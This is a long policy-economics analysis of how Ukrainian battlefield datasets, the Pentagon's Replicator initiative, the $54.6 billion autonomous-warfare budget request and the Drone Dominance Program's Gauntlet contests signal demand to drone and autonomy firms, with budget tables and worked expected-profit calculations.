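A second system, Avengers Labs, holds 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, infantry and drones, most of them from the army's battle-management software. In *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says it is virtually impossible for private companies to build a dataset of this scale and quality. The ministry says a detection system trained on the frames finds 70 percent of enemy targets in real time, but gives no false-alarm rate.

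The choice of data is itself a demand signal. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said in *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* that the system would start with ordinary and thermal images of aircraft, including the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukraine, because the military wanted interceptors that work without a pilot. A firm deciding between an interceptor and a mine-clearing robot would find training data ready for the interceptor. That data makes the interceptor cheaper to develop and more likely to work, but it does not commit anyone to buy it.

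Britain has gone further by offering the data as the reward in a solicitation. It signed an agreement with Ukraine in August 2026, and a month later its defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for Avengers Labs. According to *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026), officials particularly wanted technology that keeps working when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable. Germany had made a similar arrangement with Ukraine in April (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*).

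Russia has copied the idea or arrived at it separately. The state outlet Sputnik, in *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), reported in October that the defence ministry had built a platform giving drone developers access to combat data, and that more than 40 organisations had joined it.

The Chinese result depended on firms being able to reuse what they gained from the state. British companies cannot download the Ukrainian frames, but they could still reuse what they gain if they can keep the models they train. The Ukrainian ministry has published the conditions for applicants, such as having no Russian owners, but did not say in its announcement who keeps a trained model.

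Civilian demand will probably vary widely between products. Few private customers need software that recognises a tank, but farms and mines could use a vehicle that navigates without satellites. One of the first British projects uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that detect intruders at military bases. In *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, the UK government suggests that airports, prisons and railways could use the technology later.

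Video is also less useful to a drone than to a facial-recognition program. A drone has to recognise what is in front of it and then decide how to move, and a recording of a pilot turning left does not show what would have happened had the pilot turned right. Developers learn that from flying, so test ranges and trial flights matter as much as footage. The firms that flew their software on the Air Force's X-62A had access to such flights. Ukraine lets developers try out weapons in combat through a scheme called Test in Ukraine, which Euromaidan Press describes in *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* as part of the same system as Avengers Labs.

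No one has yet measured what the Ukrainian data has changed. The figure of 100 companies is a count of users, not products. In *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence also mentions a firm whose technology can automate 95 percent of an interception, but does not say that the firm trained it on Dataroom images. Interceptor drones were already in use when the Dataroom opened, so some of this work would have gone ahead without it. Firms gained access on different dates and to different kinds of data, so researchers could repeat the Chinese comparison if they had a record of each firm's products as complete as China's software register.

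## Replicator and the $54.6 billion request that followed it

Observers estimated that Ukraine was using as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month in 2023, and Pentagon officials wanted to apply the lesson to a possible war with China. On 28 August that year, Deputy Defence Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator initiative at a defence industry conference, with the goal of fielding "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), she meant them to offset China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and troops. She did not say which systems the Pentagon would buy or how much it would spend.

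In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the office that had taken over Replicator. Replicator had cost about $1 billion over two years, and Congress provided most of that money, though late. The new request was more than fifty times larger, and by early December 2026 Congress had appropriated none of it.

### Why Hicks chose autonomy

*Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) describes how a small team in Hicks's office prepared the announcement. Aaron Sherman was her speechwriter, so both know the history well but are defending their own work.

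In June 2023 an adviser, Joy Shanaberger, suggested that Hicks focus on one kind of capability. She argued that a quick success would make officials more willing to change how they bought everything else. Hicks soon settled on uncrewed systems, which topped the list of capabilities that commanders in the Pacific wanted DIU to speed up. The Chinese company DJI had taken over most of the commercial market for small drones, so American makers had few customers to help them grow. The armed services had also resisted uncrewed systems for years.

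Hicks had seen that resistance firsthand. For more than a decade the Navy worked towards UCLASS, a drone that would fly from aircraft carriers to find and attack targets. Around 2013 the Navy lowered its requirements, and in 2016 the defence secretary told Congress that the project would become a refuelling aircraft, now called the MQ-25 Stingray. Hicks and Sherman accept that this may have been the wisest course. But for companies, the Navy had withdrawn a demand signal after years of research. The tanker could still use software for landing a drone on a ship, but not work on hiding the aircraft from radar. The Navy remained a customer for the tanker, and the Pentagon's 2027 request includes $1.75 billion for it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

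On the day of her speech Hicks also signed the charter of a steering group that would oversee the work. The group would tackle one military gap at a time, and the charter set four conditions for choosing it:

- The gap is a key operational problem for the armed forces jointly.
- Work on it is not advancing at the speed and scale needed.
- Commanders need a solution in less than one full budget-planning cycle, which is five years.
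- Emerging commercial technology could speed up the solution.

The last two conditions exclude a good deal of research, including any idea that needs ten years of work or has no commercial base.

The charter mentioned neither autonomy nor the name Replicator. Hicks kept both from most of the department because she had seen officials delay or weaken other leaders' plans, and she expected a public promise to be hard to undo. For the same reason, she announced the goal before anyone had chosen the machines. She compared this to the moon landing, where the government set the goal and the date first. On the day of her speech, the Pentagon therefore could not tell companies which systems it would buy, which was what they most wanted to know. Hicks approved the first group in December 2023 and made some of it public in May 2024, more than eight months after the speech.

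### Money from existing budgets

When Hicks gave her speech, the Pentagon had already sent Congress its fiscal 2024 budget request. A month before the speech, Senate appropriators had objected to giving the department blanket authority to start programmes outside the yearly budget. Hicks's team therefore planned to find about $500 million for the first year in existing budget lines, or by moving money between purposes, which needs congressional approval above a certain sum. It would then request another $500 million for fiscal 2025.

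Both halves of the plan ran into delays. Congress passed the 2024 budget six months late. In the meantime the Pentagon asked to move $300 million of 2023 money, but appropriators took the money from the sources it offered and put the sums into the 2024 act instead. The act listed "more than $200,000,000" for Replicator, which Hicks and Sherman say was deliberately lower than the real figure. For 2025 Congress passed no regular defence budget and held the department to the previous year's spending lines. A $500 million item that seems to match the missing half appeared only in July 2025, in that year's reconciliation act, a month before Replicator's deadline.

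In the first year, this way of paying mostly limited the Pentagon to machines that already had a budget line. A company with a better drone that no service had planned for would have had to wait for the 2025 money.

### How a two-year deadline favoured finished products

Before the announcement, Hicks's advisers checked whether the department's budget already included the beginnings of enough systems. A year later, she said in a speech that officials had built on promising work already under way, then increased production of whatever was most practical. They studied how many units each manufacturer could produce and which existing contracts they could use to order quickly.

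Replicator also left little time for research. Soldiers first received its systems around the end of May 2024, about five months after Hicks approved them. A company cannot design, test and manufacture a new drone in that time, so the systems must have existed, at least as prototypes, before the speech. Even the full 24 months would have been a short time to develop one. Hicks's model of success was the Pentagon's purchase of mine-resistant trucks for Iraq and Afghanistan, which had cut casualties by about 75 percent compared with Humvees. Government auditors credited the trucks' rapid delivery partly to using only proven technology.

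The Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, which Hicks had backed before Replicator, gives a rough idea of how much of the Pentagon's experimental work was ready. Officials picked prototypes for joint field experiments and gave the best ones priority in the budget. Of the first 23 projects tested, nine were mature enough to pass to the services for further development and production. Replicator's planners drew on the same pool, and each of the other 14 had little chance of reaching soldiers by August 2025.

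In the firm's calculation from the first section, a deadline like this favors a firm with a working drone and spare factory capacity, because it needs little more research spending and has a good chance of technical success. A laboratory that needs four years has no chance of a sale under the initiative, however large the order. Replicator was therefore likely to increase production of existing machines and speed up the last stage of development, with little effect on the capabilities frontier. Hicks and Sherman would not see this as a failure, since they wanted to close the gap between prototype and production.

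The deadline left some room for new work. Soon after Hicks approved the first group, DIU published solicitations for capabilities that the services could not yet offer. It later funded nearly all the initial solicitations in the second group.

### What the Pentagon bought

The Pentagon has confirmed only part of the list. It includes AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a small missile that can circle an area before it strikes). It also includes two Anduril drones, the Altius-600 and the Ghost-X, and the C-100 from Performance Drone Works. Officials have said they also chose uncrewed boats and counter-drone systems. Anduril's underwater vehicle, the Dive-LD, is reportedly on the list too.

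Software was a larger part of the second group, which Hicks approved in mid-2024. Seven companies won work on autonomy and on command and control, the systems a commander uses to give orders and follow what happens. One operator cannot steer fifty drones by radio, so to work as a group the drones have to share what they see, divide up the targets and carry on when the enemy jams their radios. Drones from different makers also have to understand one another's messages. This software was the part of Replicator with the most research left to do. The Congressional Research Service judges that swarming, in which drones coordinate themselves without an operator directing each one, would probably need further advances in AI or in communications.

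Hicks also changed who paid. The Pentagon's central offices funded the coordination software, but a service that wanted to add a new machine to the second group had to find the money itself. The services still nominated and paid for cheap long-range strike weapons and small drones for infantry companies. A service that gives up something else to buy a drone is a more credible customer than one spending somebody else's money, so suppliers could treat these nominations as firmer signs of demand than the first ones.

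In November 2024 the Pentagon announced that it had considered more than 500 companies and made awards to over 30, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defence industry. More than 50 others had won subcontracts, so roughly one company in six got some work. If the 30 main contractors had received the whole $1 billion, they would have averaged about $33 million each.

Hicks had always intended to repeat the process. In September 2024 Lloyd Austin, then the defence secretary, decided that Replicator 2 would protect bases and concentrations of troops from small drones. He drew on his experience of roadside bombs in Iraq. A year later Hegseth gave the Replicator 2 money to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, which announced its first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026.

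### Hundreds delivered by the deadline

The Congressional Research Service reports, based on a remark by one former official, that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems, not thousands, by summer 2025. Hicks and Sherman cite what appears to be the same man, a military officer who left DIU in June 2025. By their account, he also said that thousands more were under contract and still in production when he left. Nobody has published a count for the end of August, when Replicator's two years ended.

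The two former officials say that Replicator was on track when they left in January 2025, but they cannot tell what happened afterwards and do not claim that the Pentagon met the target. They also point to signs that the work continued under the next president. In December 2025 the American commander in the Pacific said that Replicator was "very much alive" and that his forces were exercising with it. Hegseth, who rejected many of his predecessors' projects, told Congress that it had made "enormous strides".

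Hicks and Sherman estimate that the 2025 reconciliation act also put between $4 billion and $8 billion into expanding the kinds of systems Replicator had bought. This is weaker evidence for their case, because Congress voted the money after three years of drone warfare in Ukraine, and many lawmakers would have wanted more drones without Hicks's speech. But Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, used Replicator as his starting point when he called in April 2025 for spending $5 billion a year, so Replicator probably had some influence.

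Critics had doubted the schedule from the start. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told a House hearing in October 2023 that the Pentagon's buying system could not keep to such a timetable except in very limited circumstances and outside its normal budget rules. Judging by the delivery figures, he was mostly right, although Congress's late budgets contributed to the delay. Others worried that the money would come from missiles that matter more in the Pacific, but Hicks says she never considered such a trade. Critics also objected that small drones might lack the range for the Pacific or fail in its weather. In July 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general began an investigation that covered these questions. Some people thought Replicator was too small to matter to China.

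### What secrecy did to the signal

Hicks was addressing the Chinese military as well as American companies. She wanted Beijing to know that thousands of drones were coming, but not which ones or how the US military would use them. Chinese state television responded within days with a programme that included a hologram of her.

Companies and their investors needed the details she was withholding. The small team discovered that DIU, which normally buys commercial products, had no authority to classify information. Another office had to write the secrecy rules and finished them only in spring 2024. The Pentagon also refused to name a supplier until it had checked the company's defences against hackers. Many start-ups backed by venture capital wanted to advertise their selection but had to wait. DIU, whose job was to build private firms' confidence, pressed for more announcements than its superiors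 allowed.

In December 2023 Politico quoted anonymous executives calling Replicator "disorganized and confusing". One company executive said that without a budget it was "baseless PR spin". Christian Brose, then president of Anduril, publicly told the complainers to help or keep quiet. Anduril later became one of the named suppliers. Hicks and Sherman now concede that giving the total cost and the funding plan earlier might have prevented some of the criticism.

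On 11 March 2024 the Pentagon gave Replicator's total budget as about $1 billion over two years. Investors could then estimate prices from the promise of "multiple thousands" of systems. If the Pentagon bought at least 2,000, the average price could not exceed about $500,000, and the software had to come out of the same sum. Before March, investors could not tell whether the programme would spend $1 billion or $10 billion. A start-up with eighteen months of cash would also have spent nearly half of it in the eight months between the speech and the first named product. Secrecy therefore weakened the signal most for young companies, which Hicks most wanted to attract, while large contractors with security clearances could attend classified briefings.

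### From $225.9 million to $54.6 billion

In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Replicator had moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new division under Special Operations Command, partly because of delays. DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for up to $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. DefenseScoop (2026) noted that officials had said little about what the group did or how much progress it had made.

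The request covered much more than DAWG's own work. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of it was for "all unmanned efforts", including buying, training and maintenance. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) breaks that sum down and describes it as an investment over several years.

| Purpose | $ billion | Share | What it would pay for |
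|---|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases and industrial signal | 16.85 | 31% | Uncrewed systems for air, sea and land |
| Counter-drone defence | 14.4 | 27% | Protection for more than 250 sites, interceptors |
| Contested logistics | 13.53 | 25% | Leased supply sites, containers, transport |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | 8% | Software and testing for machines that work together |
| Force generation | 4.32 | 8% | Operators, training, exercises |

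The collaborative autonomy line is the most likely to pay for research. Although it was the second-smallest line, it was twenty times DAWG's entire 2026 budget. A company already writing coordination software for Replicator could see that the Pentagon wanted much more of it.

In one place, officials named the largest item "Industrial Demand Signal", evidently hoping that the request itself would persuade companies to expand. They did not publish the quantities or prices a company would need to respond, and the Pentagon said that further details were classified. $16.85 billion would buy about 3.4 million small drones at $5,000 each or about 34,000 larger ones at $500,000 each, and the two would require quite different factories, suppliers and engineers.

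### A separate budget bill

The Pentagon requested only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion through the normal yearly budget and the rest through reconciliation, a plan that Breaking Defense (2026) called a bet. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need in practice, so a party that controls both houses can pass one alone if almost all its members agree.

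The bet had some basis in April. Congress had passed about $152 billion for defence this way in 2025, including most of the 2026 money for the Air Force's drone wingmen. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting budget chief, said that the department used the procedure for one-time increases and for more freedom over when to spend. But a company that built a factory to fill an order funded this way might never get another order.

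Lawmakers soon gave firms reasons to doubt that Congress would approve the total. At a hearing on the Air Force's budget on 30 April, Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House panel on defence spending, told officials to put their priorities in the regular budget or in a supplemental request. In June, Senate appropriators played down the chances of another reconciliation bill for defence (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). Both armed services committees and the House appropriators backed only the $1 billion in regular money. The House Appropriations Committee also provided $1.4 billion for the counter-drone task force, about a tenth of the counter-drone sum in the larger request. Senators on the armed services committee wanted to withhold some of DAWG's money until the Pentagon delivered reports that earlier laws required.

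In July House Republicans proposed a reconciliation framework with $60 billion for defence, instead of the $350 billion the administration wanted. If DAWG had kept its original share, it would have received about $9 billion. According to *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026), the House adopted the budget resolution by two votes, but the Senate did not vote on one before the November elections.

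Democrats then won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. Three days after the vote, McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged that reconciliation was probably no longer an option. The Democrat expected to lead the House Armed Services Committee was talking about a $1 trillion limit on defence spending. On 12 November President Trump urged Senate Republicans to pass the full $350 billion before they lost their majority, and Hegseth called that sum the minimum. But Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, described the full request as unlikely to succeed and reported that some Pentagon officials were working with congressional committees on a smaller one. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America,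 *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). He added that any smaller bill would have to cover the cost of the fighting in Venezuela and Iran.

Senate appropriators offered a partial substitute. Their bill, published that month, added almost $92 billion to the Pentagon's regular request. The committee listed drones and counter-drone technology among the areas to receive it, alongside munitions, missile defence and shipbuilding. Drones could therefore get considerably more than the $1 billion, and the money would be more likely to continue in later years. But even a quarter of the increase would be less than half of what the Pentagon had requested for drones.

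### A command without its start-up money

The Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced in September 2026 depended on the same doubtful reconciliation bill for its start-up money, as Meghann Myers (2026) reported that October in Defense One, in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*. After the election, she listed the command among the projects that could collapse without funding.

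The idea has some support in Congress. In June, more than three months before Hegseth's speech, the Senate Armed Services Committee put a four-star command for autonomous warfare into its defence policy bill (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). So senators may agree to create the command without approving the sum Hegseth wanted it to spend.

The team building the command is called Project Agincourt, after the battle in which English longbowmen defeated armoured French knights. Owen West took leave from running DIU to lead it. Under the November memo that Vincent obtained, the team had until 4 December to tell the services to set up careers in robotics, and until the end of that month to talk to Congress about the command's buying powers. A commander was to be nominated in January and would face a Senate that Democrats control.

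DAWG was a separate office only briefly. By mid-October 2026 it had become part of a Task Force Autonomous Warfare inside Special Operations Command, according to Newsroom America's *Hegseth Pushes Autonomy and Defense Investment at AUSA 2026* (2026). A company that began supplying Replicator in 2024 had thus dealt with DIU, DAWG and the task force in turn, and will deal with the new command if Congress approves it.

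### What a firm could infer

| Date | Signal | Sum named | Voted by Congress | What a firm could reasonably infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Hicks's speech | None | Nothing for Replicator by name | The Pentagon wants cheap drones that are nearly ready; the amount is unknown |
| March 2024 | Press conference, 2024 act | $1bn over two years | Over $200m | Orders of about $500m a year, shared among several suppliers |
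| April 2026 | DAWG request | $54.6bn | $225.9m for 2026 | $1bn is likely; the rest depends on one bill |
| July 2026 | House framework | $60bn for all defence | Nothing for 2027 | Perhaps $9bn if DAWG keeps its share |
| December 2026 | Memo on the new command | None | Nothing for 2027 | $1bn, plus a share of the senators' increase |

The Pentagon considered more than 500 companies for Replicator, and many of the winners had never held a Pentagon contract before. Some had to strengthen their protection against hackers before the Pentagon would name them, a change the initiative clearly caused. Hicks and Sherman do not say how many firms hired engineers or dropped another project because of the speech, and the number of firms that offered a drone includes those that would have built the same drone anyway. New entrants' first contracts are better evidence, and they suggest that Replicator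 changed whom those firms sold to, much as the Air Force's open awards did.

The 2027 request could have had the opposite effect from the one its planners wanted. Companies knew that Congress would settle the matter within months, and a firm that can wait for an answer often should. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a company could spend $20 million on software for coordinating drones. If Congress votes the money, the software brings in $80 million, and if not, nothing. The company's managers put the chance at 30 percent. Starting at once is worth

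*0.3 × $80 million − $20 million = $4 million.*

If the company waits, it spends the $20 million only when the money is certain. Suppose that a late start costs it a third of its sales, so that it earns about $53 million instead of $80 million. Waiting is then worth

*0.3 × ($53 million − $20 million) = $10 million.*

Starting immediately is better only if the company would lose more than about 58 percent of its sales by waiting. That might be true of a small start-up facing a larger rival, and a contest with a fixed date can put many firms in that position, as the Pentagon's small-drone purchases do. Otherwise, a $54.6 billion request that Congress may reject gives a careful manager a reason to delay research that a smaller but certain order would have started.

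## The Drone Dominance Program's published contests

Makers of small attack drones had much less to guess about than firms weighing the $54.6 billion drone request, which didn't know what Congress would approve. In December 2025 the Pentagon published a plan for four contests, called Gauntlets, with the number of drones it would buy after each one, the price it would pay and a rough date. Congress had already approved the money, about $1.1 billion, in that year's reconciliation act. Officials promised "a steady demand signal" on the Drone Dominance Program's website.

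The drones are first-person-view weapons. A pilot wearing goggles sees through the drone's camera and flies it into the target, where it explodes. Owen West and Travis Metz, who were running the programme at the time, told senators in *The American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026) that small one-way attack drones now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine.

Officials described the plan as an "advanced market commitment" in the first solicitation, reprinted in SAM Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Phase I* (2025). Health donors use nearly the same term for a promise to buy a vaccine at a set price before any company has made it. The promise is meant to be firm enough that companies will pay for development themselves. The Pentagon likewise left development and manufacturing risk with the companies and would pay only for drones it received and accepted.

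The Pentagon's promise is weaker than the kind made for vaccines, because a company whose drone meets every requirement still earns nothing if enough rivals score higher. Officials also kept the right to change the quantities and the number of winners. A company could therefore be fairly sure that the Pentagon would buy attack drones at the stated price, but much less sure of being chosen to supply them.

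### Two totals for one budget

Official figures for the whole programme differ. Lopez (2025) reported in *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, an article for the Pentagon's news service, that the Pentagon planned to buy about 340,000 drones over four rounds. The number of winners would fall from 12 to five, the order would grow from 30,000 drones to 150,000, and the price per drone would drop from $5,000 to $2,300. In the same week, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils Drone Dominance Program with ‘Gauntlets’ to rapidly expand its small* gave the goal as more than 200,000 drones by 2027. West and Metz told senators in February that the goal was over 200,000 by January 2028. By June, the final target price had risen to about $3,000, according to the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*.

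The published prices suggest that the total of about $1.1 billion is the right one. Officials budgeted $150 million for the first round. S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), the solicitation for the second round, offers $4,500 each for 30,000 long-range drones and $3,500 each for 30,000 short-range ones, or $240 million. Companies must also supply munitions, at $3,250 each, for at least 60 percent of the drones, which adds $117 million. That leaves about $590 million for the last two rounds.

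To reach 200,000 drones, the Pentagon would need another 110,000 and could spend about $5,400 on each, including munitions. To reach 340,000, it would need another 250,000 and could spend only about $2,400 on each. At the second round's prices, munitions alone average $1,950 per drone. The Pentagon therefore cannot reach the larger total unless munitions become far cheaper or Congress provides more money, and a company planning a factory should base its plans on the smaller total.

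### The first round at Fort Benning

Hundreds of companies applied for the first round. The Pentagon invited 25, but 26 flew at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026. The extra one was apparently Skycutter, the British company that won the round. DroneXL could not find it on the published list of invitations.

Soldiers, marines and special operations troops had two hours to learn each drone. They then tried to hit a target up to 10 kilometres away and another in a mock town, sometimes one room deep inside a building. The scores combined those results with the troops' opinions and an assessment of how many drones the company could make. According to Zoldi's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*, Metz said the troops' answers to one question, whether they would take the drone to battle, correlated with all the other data. Officials warned that a powerful drone could score worse than a simpler one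 that was easier to fly, according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026).

Eleven companies won orders. Skycutter scored 99.3 out of 100 and the Californian start-up Neros 87.5, while the bottom six all scored between 70 and 73. The Pentagon planned to buy about 30,000 drones from the eleven at no more than $5,000 each.

Skycutter's Shrike 10 Fiber drone unreels up to 20 kilometres of fibre-optic cable behind it. The pilot's commands and the camera's pictures travel through the cable, so an enemy has no radio signal to jam. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*, the cable adds cost and weight, can snag, and stops the drone from circling back for a second try.

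The same article reports that the first round did not test resistance to jamming, an omission that matters a great deal for autonomy research. In Ukraine, jammers often cut the link between pilot and drone, so software that can finish the attack without the pilot may determine whether the drone hits anything. At Fort Benning, a company that had spent a year developing such software would have earned no points for it, and a drone without it could do just as well.

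Some autonomy helped, however. Metz said many successful attack runs used automated terminal guidance, in which the pilot picks the target and software steers the last stretch. Pine trees also weakened the radio signals, though nobody had planned that. Terminal guidance probably helps a soldier with two hours' training more than it helps an expert, so the emphasis on ease of use gave companies a reason to automate the final approach.

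Companies had about two months between the solicitation and the first flights, enough time to adapt a drone but not to invent one. Officials wrote on the programme's website that the round was about "selecting existing technology". Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* shows that much of this technology already existed. Auterion, which came fifth, already sold terminal guidance and software for coordinating swarms, and ModalAI, which came fourth, was known for navigation without satellites. At least four of the 11 winners, or their manufacturing partners, were already supplying drones to Ukrainian forces.

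Skycutter's co-founder told Axios that its Ukrainian partner, SkyFall, makes 123,000 drones a month. Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026) reports that the two companies redesigned the Shrike to remove Chinese parts because the American programme required it. The American signal clearly caused that redesign, but the cable that made the drone so hard to jam came from the war in Ukraine.

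### What an entrant could expect to earn

The published terms make it possible to estimate what the first round was worth to a company before it entered. If the Pentagon spent $150 million on 11 winners, each would receive $13.6 million on average. The margin is not public, but suppose it is 15 percent, so that a winner makes about $2 million. With 11 chances in 25 of winning,

*expected gain = $13.6 million × 0.15 × 11/25 = $0.9 million.*

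That would pay perhaps four engineers for a year, before subtracting the cost of the company's entry. The actual orders were smaller. Metz said in June that the Pentagon had ordered 30,000 drones, but by late August the programme's tracker listed 22,320. At $5,000 each, they were worth at most $112 million, which cuts the expected gain to under $0.7 million.

The number of winners doesn't affect the average entrant's expected gain, which is the total spending times the margin, divided by the number of entrants. If the Pentagon picks five companies instead of 11, each entrant has a smaller chance of a larger order. In the second round, spending more than doubled, to about $357 million including munitions, but the number of companies at the qualifiers also nearly doubled, to 49, so the expected gain rose only to about $1.1 million. Each additional competitor the signal attracts lowers the expected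 gain for the others.

Entrants must therefore have been betting on later orders. Even the whole programme is small by their investors' standards. At a 15 percent margin, $1.1 billion of orders would earn the winners of all four rounds a combined profit of $165 million, and Neros alone had raised more than $121 million by late 2025. Officials expect the armed services to buy drones through their regular budgets once the programme ends, and they can give a company that completes its order a follow-on production contract without another competition. Metz also expects only three or four large producers of this kind of drone to remain. But none of these later purchases is funded. The binding part of the signal, the $1.1 billion, is too small to justify the investment, so companies were relying mostly on statements, the lowest rung of the commitment ladder.

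### Late deliveries and missing parts

The first winners had to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest by about the fifth month. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that on 25 August, more than five months after the results, the tracker showed 13,440 of the 22,320 drones delivered, or 60 percent. Only three of the 11 companies had finished. Neros finished first, in early July, and got an order for 2,000 more. Perennial Autonomy, which had taken over the third-placed company's order, had delivered none. Officials pay only for drones they formally accept, and they had not yet accepted any from Skycutter, ModalAI or Ukrainian Defense Drones.

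Roblin blames a shortage of motors, batteries, chips, sensors and other parts made outside China. Russia and Ukraine build millions of drones a year from cheap Chinese components that American law bars from US military drones. West and Metz had already warned senators in February that the first order might strain component makers, and Roblin writes that the contracts were meant to cause a shortage that would persuade suppliers to expand.

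The programme may have steered companies most through its rules on parts. From the second round on, the Pentagon would not buy drones with Chinese motors or batteries, and it published a schedule of further restrictions so that companies could plan for them. Neros intends to make its own motors. An executive at Performance Drone Works, which lost in the first round, said in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials* that many companies were being set up to supply motors and batteries. This new industrial work does not directly advance autonomy, and few American customers had been willing to pay for it because Chinese parts were cheaper.

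Late delivery became more expensive in the second round. The Pentagon would cut the payment by 20 percent for drones that arrived between five and eight months after the order, and could cancel any still undelivered after that. A company with a 15 percent margin would lose money on every late drone. This gives managers a strong reason to assign their next engineer to production.

### What the second round changed

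| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 26 | 49 at qualifiers, 19 in the final |
| Winners | 11 | 9, sharing 10 places |
| Planned purchase | about 30,000 drones | about 60,000 drones |
| Price per drone | up to $5,000 | $4,500 long range, $3,500 short range |
| Missions | Every drone tried both | Separate contests for each |
| Jamming | Not tested | Part of the missions |
| Troops' training | Two hours | About three days |
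| Autonomy | No separate credit | A possible advantage, not a requirement |

Companies had some warning of the harder test, because West and Metz told senators in February, before the first flights, that each round would bring more interference with communications and navigation. The solicitation came out in April, and the qualifiers were in June in Michigan, where each company used up at least 20 drones at its own expense. The best companies then had to build 120 more drones on time to reach the final at Fort Carson, Colorado, in late summer.

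In the solicitation, officials named three kinds of autonomy that might set a drone apart: recognising or locking on to a target, letting one person control several drones, and carrying on after the command link fails. They wrote that drones with such features should do better than ones that need a pilot's constant attention, but they kept the scoring formula secret. Companies knew the exact price the Pentagon would pay for a drone but could not calculate how many points they would gain from a year of software development.

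The drones flew farther than in the first round. All 11 long-range models reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 percent of the drones in the first round had reached 10, according to officials whom Harper quotes. The comparison overstates how much the drones improved, because officials had eliminated any long-range model that could not fly 10 kilometres at the qualifiers, the troops had more training, and short-range models no longer had to attempt the distance.

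Neros's success is the clearest sign that jamming shifted the results towards autonomy. Its winning design, the Archer AI, can fly itself to a target that the operator has selected, an ability the company calls critical where the enemy blocks communications. It came first in the short-range contest and third in the long-range one. Terrill (2026) reports in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* that the Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros, the largest total, and 8,000 from Perennial, which won the long-range contest and also advertised its drones' autonomous attacks. Skycutter fell to fourth at long range and did not place at short range. Officials had planned to test cable-guided drones both with and without the cable at the qualifiers, so the cable alone was no longer enough.

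It is less clear that the contest caused companies to develop this software. Neros had been sending Archers to Ukraine and revising them since 2023, in a war where both sides use jamming. Auterion, which had sold terminal guidance before the programme began, did not place in the second round. Four of the nine companies that won in the second round had also won in the first, if Perennial counts as the successor to the company whose order it took over. Three others had entered the first round and lost, and two were new. Vector, one of the three that had lost, did well in the first round's urban mission, so it might have won a separate short-range contest with the drone it already had.

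Performance Drone Works gives the most direct account of a design change. After the first round, it simplified the steps a soldier follows from unpacking the drone to hitting the target, and it worked to move jam-resistant radios and navigation from its larger C100 into its attack drone. The company already had the technology, and the contest affected which product received it and how soon. It still did not reach the final.

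The pace of the rounds also limits what they can steer. The six months between rounds is not enough time to start a research project, and some think it is too long to keep up with the war. At a Senate hearing in March, Jeanne Shaheen said Ukrainian makers had told her they change their drones every two weeks, DroneXL reported. The solicitation for the third round opened on 28 September and closed on 13 October, according to NSTXL's *Drone Dominance*. Officials expect to hold that contest next spring, so a company that wants to compete on autonomy must already have most of the technology.

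The Pentagon announced the direction of all four rounds at the start, so companies can plan further ahead. According to programme documents, the third and fourth rounds are expected to test one operator controlling several drones, as well as more advanced autonomy. A laboratory that trusted these plans in December 2025 had nearly two years to prepare for the last contest, which officials expect to finish in autumn 2027.

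### A fixed price and the cost of autonomy

Because the price is fixed, a company keeps any savings and bears the full cost of any feature it adds. Suppose a long-range drone sells for $4,500 and earns its maker $675, a 15 percent margin. If a better processor and camera for automatic targeting cost a hypothetical $200 per drone, the profit would fall to $475. Whether the feature raises total profit then depends on the order sizes the Pentagon has published for each place in the contest.

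| What the feature does | Drones ordered | Profit without it | Profit with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts the company from no order to fifth place | 0 → 4,000 | $0 | $1.9m |
| Lifts it from fifth place to first | 4,000 → 8,000 | $2.7m | $3.8m |
| Lifts it from third place to second | 6,000 → 7,000 | $4.1m | $3.3m |

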